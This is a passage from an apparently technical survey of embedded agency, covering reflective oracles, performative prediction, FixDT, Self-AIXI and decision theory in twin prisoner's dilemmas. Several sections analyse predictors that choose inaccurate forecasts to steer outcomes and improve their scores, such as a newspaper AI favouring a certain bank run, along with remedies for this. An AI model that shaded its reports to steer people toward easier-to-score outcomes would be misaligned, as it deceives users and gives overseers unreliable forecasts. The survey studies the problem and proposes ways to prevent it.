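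The rescaled version may learn slowly, though. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that its squared errors on the bits that a rule covers have a finite sum, but their upper bound on that sum roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the rule's program. They don't know whether a much lower bound holds. They also found that for some rules the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. Rules that label items, such as one that sorts films into colour and black and white, are easier to learn. If such a rule also runs within a set time, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows only as a power of the program's length.

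*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves much better guarantees for a predictor that mixes all the hypotheses a machine can express with a reflective oracle. The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor has no such hypothesis in its mixture because no program can compute its forecasts, but the reflective predictor does, because a machine with the oracle can compute them.

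Suppose the hybrid has a prior weight of one in a thousand. The predictor then gives any sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the hybrid gives it. The two agree on every odd bit, so the predictor's probability can fall below the hybrid's, by at most that factor of a thousand, only because of the even bits. Since 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times is less than a thousandth, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.5 or less at most nine times. It can give it 0.9 or less at most 65 times. The sum of its unsquared shortfalls from certainty on the even bits is at most 6.9, however long the sequence is and whatever the odd bits are.

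In general, Kusum's limit on the squared errors is proportional to the length of the rule's description. For a rule of 100 bits, it is about 35, plus a constant that depends on the predictor. The rule can also give only a range for a probability, such as "after a wet day, the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8". The predictor's forecasts then approach that range, with probability 1, under any process that keeps to it. A similar result covers events within a fixed number of future steps.

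Kusum also shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, provided the test uses smooth weights, as in Foster and Hart's continuous calibration. This includes sequences that no machine can generate even with the oracle, such as weather that depends on the exact forecast and always contradicts it. Against such weather, the forecasts approach 0.5 and it rains on about half the days. Other methods had already achieved calibration on every sequence without an oracle. With the oracle, the same predictor also learns every computable rule, including partial ones, at a rate that depends on how simple the rule is.

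### Predicting without a full model of oneself

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) had found a way to learn partial rules without a reflective oracle. Kosoy objects that ordinary learning guarantees require a world simpler than the observer, and proposes learning the simple features of a world that may be arbitrarily complicated. An *incomplete model* describes some of those features and leaves the rest unspecified. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions over possible futures, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

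In one of Kosoy's examples, a sensor with three possible readings gives a uniformly random one 30 per cent of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is observing. The incomplete model contains every distribution that meets this condition, so a predictor that uses it doesn't need any assumptions about what the sensor is observing.

Kosoy's forecaster takes a list of incomplete models and converges to every one that is true. For example, suppose one model says that even bits repeat odd bits, and another says that ones are never more than twice as likely as zeros. If both are true, the forecasts will come to satisfy both. The method is similar to logical induction. Each incomplete model gets a group of gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts violate it. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as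 a whole can't profit, and a theorem related to Kakutani's guarantees that such probabilities exist.

The guarantee holds even if the world responds to the forecasts, as long as the world's behavior stays within the model. This makes incomplete models attractive for an embedded predictor. The program that forecasts a building's electricity use might have only a rough range for the power its own computation draws, such as 200 to 300 watts. An incomplete model lets it use that range without simulating itself to get a more precise figure, and without sharing an oracle with other agents.

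The drawback is that an incomplete model gives no forecast for whatever it leaves unspecified. If the weather contradicts every forecast, the only incomplete models that are true of it may allow any weather the next day, so the forecaster learns nothing about the next day's weather. It can still learn that the river rises the day after rain. Kosoy's theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes and does not account for the computation required. Kusum covers a narrower class of models, those that put computable limits on probabilities, but proves an explicit limit on the errors of a predictor that was not designed for those models.

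### Whose oracle, and which answer?

Even with unlimited time to approximate an oracle, the reflective results hold only if all the players use the same one. Suppose two drivers are approaching each other, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. One reflective oracle answers every question as if both will keep left, another answers as if both will keep right, and each is self-consistent. If the drivers consult different oracles, each expects to pass safely, but they collide.

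Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for players in general. They think it might be a reasonable model of people with a common culture, or of parts of a single mind. It is easiest to defend for one agent that predicts itself, which can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. The surroundings need not contain an oracle. In this respect, self-prediction is easier than predicting a rival, because the agent does not have to agree on an oracle with anyone else.

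A shared oracle also settles questions that the players' circumstances leave open. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs the answer. The oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0, or toss a fair coin, and each is correct given the output it produces. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, as for the agent that follows the majority of three draws. Nothing about the machine favours any of them, but every reflective oracle selects one. In the search that Leike and colleagues describe, the result can depend on the order of the questions and on arbitrary choices among consistent answers.

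The oracle deals differently with two of the problems that people call paradoxes. When no definite forecast would be consistent, it randomizes, which makes the forecast correct for a reason anyone can check. It also picks one forecast when several would be consistent, but there is no stated reason for that choice, so a player who learns to predict the others has partly learned facts about the oracle.

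The choice can also be bad for everybody. Both drivers tossing coins is also an equilibrium, and it makes them collide half the time. A one-round prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so agents of the kind Fallenstein and colleagues describe defect even against exact copies of themselves. In a series of forum posts, Garrabrant introduced "cooperative oracles" as a refinement of reflective oracles, drawing on ideas about bargaining and outcomes that can't be improved for one player without harming another. The *mirix stanford report* tried a standard device from game theory, which adds a little noise to the oracle's answers and keeps only the equilibria that survive as the noise shrinks to zero. This removes equilibria that depend on nobody making a mistake. All three equilibria in the driving example survive, so it would still depend on the oracle which side of the road the drivers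 use and whether they agree on one.

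## Predictors whose answers change what they are scored on (2017–2026)

A reflective oracle gives one of several consistent answers, without a stated reason for giving that one. Training could favor a particular answer, because developers adjust a predictor until it scores well, and one consistent answer may score better than another. If people read the predictor's answers and react to them, the answers also change the outcomes developers use to score it.

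### Why an inaccurate forecast can score best

Developers often train predictors with a *proper scoring rule*, a reward under which reporting one's true probability is best, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule charges the predictor its squared error. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the event is. If q is fixed, the predictor can reduce only the first term, so p = q is best.

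Now suppose the forecast affects q through the response map f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point 0.6, which has an expected error of 0.24. A forecast of 0.575 raises the true probability to 0.6125. The first term is then about 0.0014, but the second falls to about 0.2373. The exact total is 0.23875, the lowest any forecast can achieve. This slightly inaccurate forecast has a lower expected error than the accurate one because it makes the event slightly easier to predict.

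The gain is larger if people follow the forecast instead of resisting it. Under f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only accurate forecast is again 0.6, with an expected error of 0.24, but the best-scoring forecast is 1. The event then happens 80 per cent of the time, and the expected error falls to 0.2.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this in every case. For any strictly proper rule and any number between 0 and 1, there is a response map that has that number as its only fixed point but gives an inaccurate report a better score. They also show that such cases are typical. If a smooth response map is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. Near a fixed point, the penalty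 for a misreport of size d is proportional to d², but the resulting change in the event's uncertainty is proportional to d, which is larger when d is small. Under squared error, the exceptions are a fixed point at exactly one half and a response map that is flat at the fixed point.

They also bound the error of the best-scoring report. With squared-error scoring and two outcomes, the report differs from the true probability by at most the steepest slope of the response map multiplied by the report's distance from one half. For the report of 0.575, the bound is 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375, which equals the actual error. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear response maps, the best-scoring report was on average 0.1 away from the true probabilities.

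Their example of a bank run shows what the score leaves out. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money or leave it in accordingly. The response map is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate forecasts. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected error of 0.09, although the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other. The best-scoring forecast of all is a certain run. It makes the true probability 94.6 per cent and has an expected error of only 0.054.

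### Does training find these forecasts?

The forum post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a system trained only to predict could end up steering events. In its example, a system learns to predict the footage from a camera in an AI laboratory. The researchers consult it before making decisions, so its forecasts affect the footage. Suppose Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and checks the forecast. If the system predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she does. According to the post, the system would give whichever forecast was easier to get right.

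The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the system predicts a denunciation in 70 per cent of such cases and support in 30 per cent, and each prediction comes true. The footage then shows a denunciation 70 per cent of the time, as predicted, so training has nothing to correct. If support is easier to predict in detail, the system gets better at the details without predicting support more often.

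This holds only if both predictions come true equally reliably. A commenter on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) worked out a case where they don't. When the system predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B otherwise, but a prediction of B always comes true. The system draws each prediction at random from its current beliefs. If it gives A a probability of p, A happens with frequency 0.99p. Each time the system corrects its belief to the observed frequency, p shrinks by one per cent, so it halves in 69 corrections and approaches zero. The system ends up predicting B almost every time, though no part of it searches for the more reliable prediction.

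The "Predict-O-Matic" is a machine in a story that Abram Demski posted two days before Maxwell's piece. In the story, people worry that a machine trained to predict will learn to make its predictions come true. Maxwell doubted that this would happen by default, because a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. The machine might therefore represent a device that makes accurate forecasts without identifying that device as itself. Modelling the device in detail would require simulating a machine that was simulating itself. The Predict-O-Matic would then either run for ever or fall back on a coarse description, and neither outcome requires it to search for self-fulfilling predictions.

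One critic replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Maxwell answered that a compression program has no special advantage at compressing its own source code.

Another critic argued that a machine's forecasts can't affect its score if the developers collect all the training data beforehand. But if the machine forecasts live events and the developers score it afterwards, training will favour versions whose forecasts come true once made. Maxwell regarded the second method as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and not the kind of training he had meant. The critic replied that developers might set it up without noticing the difference.

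The critic is right that live data matter, but so does how the developers update the model. The usual method, *gradient descent*, nudges the forecast in the direction that would have reduced its error on the outcome that occurred. It does not account for how a different forecast might have changed the outcome. Under f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the event happens 61.25 per cent of the time when the forecast is 0.575, so the nudges raise the forecast, on average, until it reaches 0.6. If the developers instead tried many variants of the predictor and kept the one that scored best, they would end up with a forecast of 0.575.

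In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described three ways a machine could reach a fixed point without self-awareness.

The first requires only that the machine believe some predictor, perhaps a different machine, is always right. If the machine composes a million stories about the future, each with a different forecast by that predictor, and discards those in which the forecast fails, only self-fulfilling forecasts remain. Maxwell conceded that if the machine instead revises a single story bit by bit, it may never reach a self-fulfilling forecast.

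The second involves a machine that underestimates its own computing power. It simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, and so on until the innermost copy crashes. The copy running that one works out what people would do after a crash and forecasts that. The next copy outwards works out what people would do after hearing that forecast, and so on. Each layer applies the response map once, so under f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, ten layers bring any starting forecast to within 0.001 of 0.6.

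The third is repeated use. If the operators keep asking the same question, and the machine has access to its previous answer and to how people respond to it, its answers may change each time until they reach one that stays correct after people respond. Two machines with no information about themselves could do the same by using each other's forecasts as input.

The last two are forms of repeated correction, so they lead to attracting fixed points, where there are any, rather than to the forecasts that score best. They can still do harm. In the bank-run example, correction moves any starting forecast above 0.6 towards 0.9, where the bank probably fails.

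### Retraining on data the model has changed

Companies create the same feedback when they retrain a model on recent data that the model has influenced. Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its main definitions in 2020. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data its own use produces, no other model would have a lower loss. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. If a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, then under squared error the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 0.575.

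Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give its owner a reason to change it, even if another model would do better once in use. They distinguish two ways to reduce the loss, *learning*, which fits the model to the present data, and *steering*, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. Going from 0.6 to 0.575 is steering because it adds 0.0014 of inaccuracy but removes 0.0027 of uncertainty.

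In the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change, and γ is the least curvature of the loss as the model changes. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can prevent retraining from converging. In their example, the model is a number θ from −1 to 1, the data are a single number y = εθ, where ε is small and positive, and the loss is yθ. If θ is 1, y is slightly positive, and the model with the lowest loss on that data is −1. That model makes y slightly negative, so the next model is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting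 there.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that when the loss curves enough and the feedback is weak, stable and optimal models lie close together. An optimal model is generally harder to find than a stable one, because the data show only how people responded to models already in use. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that every method then available relied on strong assumptions about how people respond.

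Researchers then asked whether another method could find a stable model when retraining fails. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that almost as soon as the factor εβ/γ exceeds 1, the problem becomes PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A solution always exists, but computer scientists know of no efficient way to find one and doubt that there is any. The problem is this hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. For a single probability with a known continuous response map, a forecaster can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half in which the map crosses the diagonal.

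Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. They start from any learning method with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss per round approaches, or beats, that of the best single model in hindsight. The mixture uses each of the method's successive models equally often, and it is approximately stable however people respond, even if the response jumps. Jumps are common in practice. Public schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and in data from Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps there.

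The wired-up machine, which picks 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, has no stable forecast. If a predictor starts at 0.5 and then always forecasts the average of the machine's past picks, the machine alternates between 0 and 1, as dry and rainy days did for the Bayesian forecaster. A mixture of these forecasts is stable in the long run, because no fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on the same picks. Under Farina and Perdomo's bound, a mixture of 1,000 such forecasts is within 0.008 of stable, on average. The owner of a stable mixture has no reason to replace it with a single model, but its individual forecasts may still be poor, since the machine picks 0 every time it receives a forecast of 0.5.

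All these results concern how a model performs on the data that it produces. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study how well a model trained on some people will work on others when both groups react to it. In the worst case, an app's existing users do what it predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so its record looks excellent but is misleading. They find that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less can be learned about the world from the results, though retraining on the affected data can improve the guarantees on how well the model will work on other people.

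### Changing the score

One remedy is to design the scoring rule around the feedback. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the slope of the response map has a known upper bound, some proper rule brings the best-scoring report as close as desired to the true probability. Their rules make the penalty for a misreport grow exponentially with the probability. If the slope can be as large as 0.5 and the designer accepts an error of at most one percentage point, the rule must penalize a small misreport near two thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal one near one half. A predictor trained this way could be inaccurate for probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has a similar imbalance.

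These rules also favour the highest or the lowest of several fixed points, so the designer still has to know which one is desirable. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to keep the scoring rule and change how the predictor uses it. The predictor should choose its report as if the outcome probabilities were fixed, then repeat with the new probabilities that result. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent and prediction markets with small traders both work this way and lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. When there are several fixed points, the result depends on factors such as the starting forecast, which they regard as safer than having the predictor choose a fixed point to improve its score.

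In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring only the answers that nobody reads. Before the machine answers, a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people see it, and the machine gets the same reward whatever happens. Occasionally the operators hide the answer until the outcome is known, then score it. So the machine does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. An unread answer can't influence people, so the machine gains nothing by trying to steer them.

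With this method, the answers people read may be wrong. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 if nobody reads a forecast, and f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p if people read a forecast of p. The machine will answer 0.8, but if people read that answer, the probability becomes 0.5. This does little harm if the answer is a warning, since a warning is meant to change what happens, but the answer is useless to someone who needs to know what will happen after it is announced. The method is also slow. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and they have to manage without each answer they hide, which sometimes causes problems.

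Maxwell suggested asking for something similar directly. The operators would ask what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, and then what will happen if they take a particular action. The first question should also assume that people ignore every other powerful predictor, because otherwise the machine might look for forecasts that those predictors could fulfill.

### Choosing a belief for its results

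These remedies all try to stop a predictor from choosing among fixed points for its own ends. *FixDT* (Demski 2023) explores the opposite idea, that an agent should make decisions by choosing among fixed points. The name, short for "fixed-point decision theory", comes from Scott Garrabrant. Demski's first example is the railway platform in the Harry Potter books that people can reach only if they believe they can walk through a wall, so somebody who wants to catch the train should believe it.

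A FixDT agent starts with a response map rather than a set of probabilities. For any set of beliefs the agent might hold, the map gives the probabilities it thinks would be right if it held them. The agent's beliefs must be a fixed point of this map, and if there are several fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected value. Demski requires the map to be continuous so that a fixed point always exists.

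Actions then need no separate treatment. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run when the robot's probability that the motor will run is high, and to stop when it is low. "The motor will run" and "the motor will stop" are both self-fulfilling beliefs. If running is worth more, the robot adopts the first belief and the motor runs. Joyce described a person's decisions in much the same way, but FixDT extends the idea to anything that responds to the agent's beliefs.

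Demski thinks the theory runs into trouble when the agent has to learn the response map, because the agent sees what happens after it adopts a belief but never what would have happened after a different one. Suppose the true map for the motor is p²(3 − 2p), with fixed points at 0, one half and 1, and the robot wants the motor to run. Suppose it also considers a false hypothesis, that the right probability is always half of whatever it currently believes. If it averages the two with equal weight, the only fixed point is 0. The robot then believes that the motor won't run, and it doesn't. This outcome fits both hypotheses, so the false one keeps its weight, and the robot never discovers that it could have run the motor.

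Repelling fixed points are especially hard to learn. In the bank-run example, a forecast of 0.6 is correct, but each correction increases a nearby forecast's distance from 0.6 by about 22 per cent. Even a forecaster who starts at exactly 0.6 is unlikely to stay there, because the observed frequency over 100 similar banks will typically differ from 60 per cent by about five points. At the attracting points, 0.1 and 0.9, correction reduces such errors, so an agent can learn those points from experience, though a repelling point may have a much better outcome.

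Demski's illustration is a news network that reports how many banks are likely to fail. It tries to report accurate figures, and if it thinks several would be accurate, it chooses the lowest. But each week about 5 per cent more banks suffer runs than it forecast. If it forecasts 100, 105 banks suffer runs. It then forecasts 105 and about 110 do, so its honest corrections make the crisis worse. The executives then tell the reporters to publish 10 per cent less than their honest estimate. The total falls by 5.5 per cent a week, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. But the published figures are no longer honest forecasts, and once viewers notice the discount, they will add it back and the runs will increase again.

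The idea of biasing beliefs towards success comes from active inference. Demski also considers putting the bias in the motor, so that the robot runs more often than it expects to whenever running is better. This makes the good fixed points attracting, but the motor then needs information about which outcomes are good. In the extreme case, the motor makes the whole decision, which is ordinary decision theory again.

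A reader who reviewed the post saw nothing wrong with using only attracting fixed points and sketched how an agent could learn with them. The agent watches two switches without knowing which one follows its beliefs and which behaves like a fair coin. The first switch exaggerates the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.6, the switch goes up about 79 per cent of the time. Certainty in either direction is then an attracting fixed point. The switch that follows the agent's beliefs soon builds up a lopsided record while the other stays near even, so the agent learns which one it controls. If the first switch instead went up only 50.4 per cent of the time at a belief of 0.6, an even chance would be the only attracting fixed point, and the agent would have nothing to choose. The argument is not proven, but it suggests that an agent can learn to control things that amplify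 its beliefs.

Demski has also proposed tracking what he calls "steam", roughly how much commitment a plan has behind it. An idea gains steam as someone starts to plan around it and then to act on it. He suggests treating steam as a third quantity alongside probability and value, partly to deal with the agent that trusts itself to do a task later and so puts it off for ever. If the agent has to divide a limited amount of steam among its projects, it can't rely on having enough for the task later.

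Demski hasn't published a formal definition of steam, and it isn't clear that steam is separate from probability. His simplest version is the agent's own probability that it will carry out the plan, and he later said he mostly thinks of it that way. One of his examples fits this version well. An agent that is good at puzzles but believes it is bad at them will avoid puzzles when it can and give up early on the rest, so it will solve very few, as it predicted.

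## Agents that predict their own actions (2023–2026)

An agent that avoids puzzles because it expects to give up on them uses a forecast of its later behaviour to decide what to do now. Since 2023 a few theorists have studied ideal agents that base every decision partly on such forecasts. They started from an older ideal agent, AIXI, which assumes that it will always take the best action later.

In 2000, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that keeps a Bayesian mixture of every environment a program can express. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each *percept* (an observation together with a reward) after any history of acts and percepts. Before each act, AIXI considers every possible sequence of future acts and percepts, and it picks the act with the highest expected total reward. With two possible acts and two possible percepts, looking 20 steps ahead means considering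 more than a trillion histories, and AIXI repeats the calculation after every percept. Its hypotheses describe how the environment responds to its acts, but none of them includes AIXI itself. They also can't include a second AIXI, because they are limited to environments a program can express, and no program can do AIXI's planning.

### Planning with a forecast of oneself

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with learning. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a mixture, ζ, of policies that it might be running. It updates the weights of these policies after each of its own actions, so it learns about itself by observing what it does, as it would learn about any other agent.

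Self-AIXI chooses its acts with two formulas:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γV(hae)]

V(h) = Σ ζ(b | h) × Q(h, b)

In the first formula, h is the history so far and a is an act the agent is considering. The sum runs over every percept e that might follow, and ξ(e | h, a) is the probability the environment mixture gives to that percept. The reward in the percept is r. The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of continuing from a given history, and hae is the history h followed by a and e. In the second formula, the sum runs over every act b the agent might take next, and ζ(b | h) is the probability the policy mixture gives to b.

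Q(h, a) is therefore the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and then acts as it predicts it will. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. For AIXI, V is the Q of the best next action, whereas for Self-AIXI, V is an average of Q over the actions it predicts it might take.

Suppose, ignoring γ, that an agent faces two doors. Door A gives a reward of 9 and ends the game. Door B gives no reward but leads to a choice between 10 and 2. AIXI goes through B because it will then take the 10. Self-AIXI gives equal weight to two policies. Both toss a coin at the doors, but behind B one always takes the 10 and the other tosses a coin again. Self-AIXI therefore expects to take the 10 with probability 0.75, so it values B at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and goes through A.

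This forecast is too pessimistic, because if Self-AIXI ever faced the choice between 10 and 2, it would compare them and take the 10. Suppose it faces that choice twice without the doors and takes the 10 both times. The weight of the first policy rises to 0.8 and the forecast to 0.9. Door B is then worth 9.2, so Self-AIXI goes through B next time.

The agent never treats the probability that it will choose an act now as a reason to choose it, so it follows the rule that Levi and Joyce agreed on. It forecasts only its later acts, much as Professor Procrastinate does when he wonders whether he would write the review, but unlike him it can expect to improve. Meulemans and colleagues explain that such an agent at first looks one step ahead. Once its self-model has learned this habit, its forecasts describe an agent that looks one step ahead, so adding another step of comparison amounts to looking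 two steps ahead, and so on.

Game-playing programs such as MuZero already do something similar by training a network to predict the moves their own search recommends. Catt and colleagues also compared a practical approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and just as well in the other two.

### Putting the agent on its own list

Catt and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's on average. The proof starts from the fact that if ζ has learned to predict the agent, the action ζ forecasts is worth nearly as much as the best next action. The agent then loses only a small amount, β, in any one step, but these losses could add up over a long future.

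To bound the total, let D be the average shortfall from the best achievable value. One assumption is that the expected shortfall after an unusual act is at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's normal acts. This gives D ≤ β + γ(1 + α)D, so D ≤ β/(1 − γ(1 + α)) when γ(1 + α) is less than 1. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 18 times β, so it approaches zero as β does. If α is 0.12 instead, γ(1 + α) is greater than 1 and the argument gives no bound.

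The other assumption is that the agent's own policy is among the hypotheses in ζ. Without it, the Bayesian guarantee doesn't apply, and ζ may never learn to predict the agent. Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that meets this condition. They note that a designer can always add a mixture to its own list of hypotheses, which only changes the weights. But Self-AIXI's policy is a response to the mixture, not the mixture itself, so finding such a set is the grain of truth problem with only one player.

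Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem by using the set of policies that a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out. Such a machine can compute the forecasts of both mixtures to any desired precision and use the oracle to determine which action has the higher Q-value, so Self-AIXI's policy is in the set. In one version of the result only the policies use the oracle, and in another the environment can use it too.

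The second version covers worlds that react to the agent's forecasts of itself. Suppose the agent is rewarded for choosing whichever of two acts has the lower probability under its own policy mixture, and has learned this rule. As with the weather that reverses a reflective predictor's forecasts, the forecast eventually stays at exactly one half, and the agent chooses at random, with the probability of each act approaching one half. Rewarding the agent for surprising itself therefore doesn't prevent accurate self-prediction, provided that the world has access to the forecast only through the oracle.

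Wyeth and colleagues called the assumption about unusual acts "technical and slightly unnatural" and pointed out that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

They also corrected Catt and colleagues' formula for the value of an act, which averaged over policies using the weights the policies had before the act. The correction updates those weights, because the act is evidence about which policy the agent is running. In the two-door example, an agent might give equal weight to a bold policy and a timid one. The bold policy goes through B and takes the 10. The timid policy goes through A, and would take the 2 if it were behind B. With the old weights, door B is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the agent goes through A. With the corrected weights, going through B shows that the agent is bold, so B is worth 10 and the agent goes through B.

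### One's own act as evidence

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the uncorrected formula would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of causal decision theorist for one step. A *causal decision theorist* judges acts by what they would bring about, and keeps the same beliefs about everything the acts don't affect when comparing them. An *evidential decision theorist* judges an act by what she would expect on learning that she had done it. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the second box are already fixed, so a causal theorist takes both boxes. An evidential theorist takes only the second box, because taking only that box is a strong sign that it contains the million.

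Self-AIXI treats its actions as evidence only about itself. It uses its actions to update its weights on policies and its percepts to update its weights on environments, and it keeps the two sets separate. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the agent learns nothing new about the copy's choice from making its own.

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues replaced the two mixtures with one. The hypotheses in this mixture, called *universes*, each describe the agent and its surroundings together and give probabilities for the agent's acts and percepts. An act now changes the weight of every universe, and the agent uses the new weights to predict what will happen.

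Suppose the agent is about to play one round with another player, and each must cooperate or defect. The agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. The agent therefore starts with a probability of 0.5 that the other player cooperates. If it assumes it will cooperate, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it assumes it will defect, that probability falls to 0.18. Neither player influences the other in either universe. The acts are linked only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

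Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links are common. Two AI systems may run the same underlying model, two animals may share genes, and two strangers may have found the same good solution to a problem. An agent that allows for these similarities can also learn faster. Suppose each of two players could have any of 1,000 policies. If the agent treats the players' policies as independent and equally likely, each pair of policies has a weight of one in a million. If it instead gives half its weight to identical pairs, each of those has a weight of about one in 2,000. The limit on the agent's total forecasting error is the natural logarithm of one over the true pair's weight. This limit falls from 13.8 to 7.6 if the players have the same policy, but rises to 14.5 if they don't.

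A preference for simple hypotheses already favours universes in which agents have similar policies. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, whereas one with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links the agent to its surroundings, whatever programming language defines simplicity, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of agent and surroundings.

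### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The link matters most when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let m be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, whichever act the agent chooses. For an evidential agent, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m is above 3/4. For an exact copy, m is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. In the example with two universes, m is 0.82, so cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36.

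A causal agent assigns the same probability, q, to the other player cooperating whether it cooperates or defects itself. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q. Because defecting is always worth 1 more, the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built with reflective oracles defect even against copies of themselves.

Meulemans and colleagues think evidential reasoning is right for an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it predicts. The agent's choice is itself an event in that world, so the agent discards useful information if it ignores what the choice indicates about other events. Causal decision theory instead treats an act as an intervention from outside, which makes sense for an engineer who flips a switch on a machine she is testing.

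A causal theorist can accept all this about prediction and still defect. She agrees that if she defects, her twin has probably defected too. But her defecting doesn't make the twin defect, and whatever the twin does, she gets 1 more by defecting. The usual objection to evidential decision theorists is that they confuse good news with good results. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a love of cheese, and cheese is harmless. Eating cheese is then bad news, but giving it up protects nobody. Evidential theorists often reply that someone who already knows she loves cheese learns nothing more about her genes by eating some. This reply works for the cheese but not for the twins, because a player who hasn't yet decided can't already know what her decision will show.

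Philosophers still disagree about causal and evidential decision theory. The disagreement matters less for self-prediction than it might seem, because causal and evidential agents could use the same mixture of universes and make the same forecasts of themselves. They would differ only in whether they update the mixture on an act before calculating the act's value.

Their behaviour need not differ either. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment that also learns to cooperate with a copy. It believes that the other player copies whatever it does, and therefore that its own cooperation causes the other's. This belief is false, because both move at the same time, but nothing the agent sees contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential explanation because a universe with two identical players is simpler than one with an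 environment that copies the agent, which looks contrived.

### Finding out that the other player is a copy

Few real agents are certain that they face a copy. Meulemans and colleagues show how two identical agents could infer that they are copies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent cares only about the current round. It assigns some prior probability to the hypothesis that the other player has the same policy as itself, and the rest to the hypothesis that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool.

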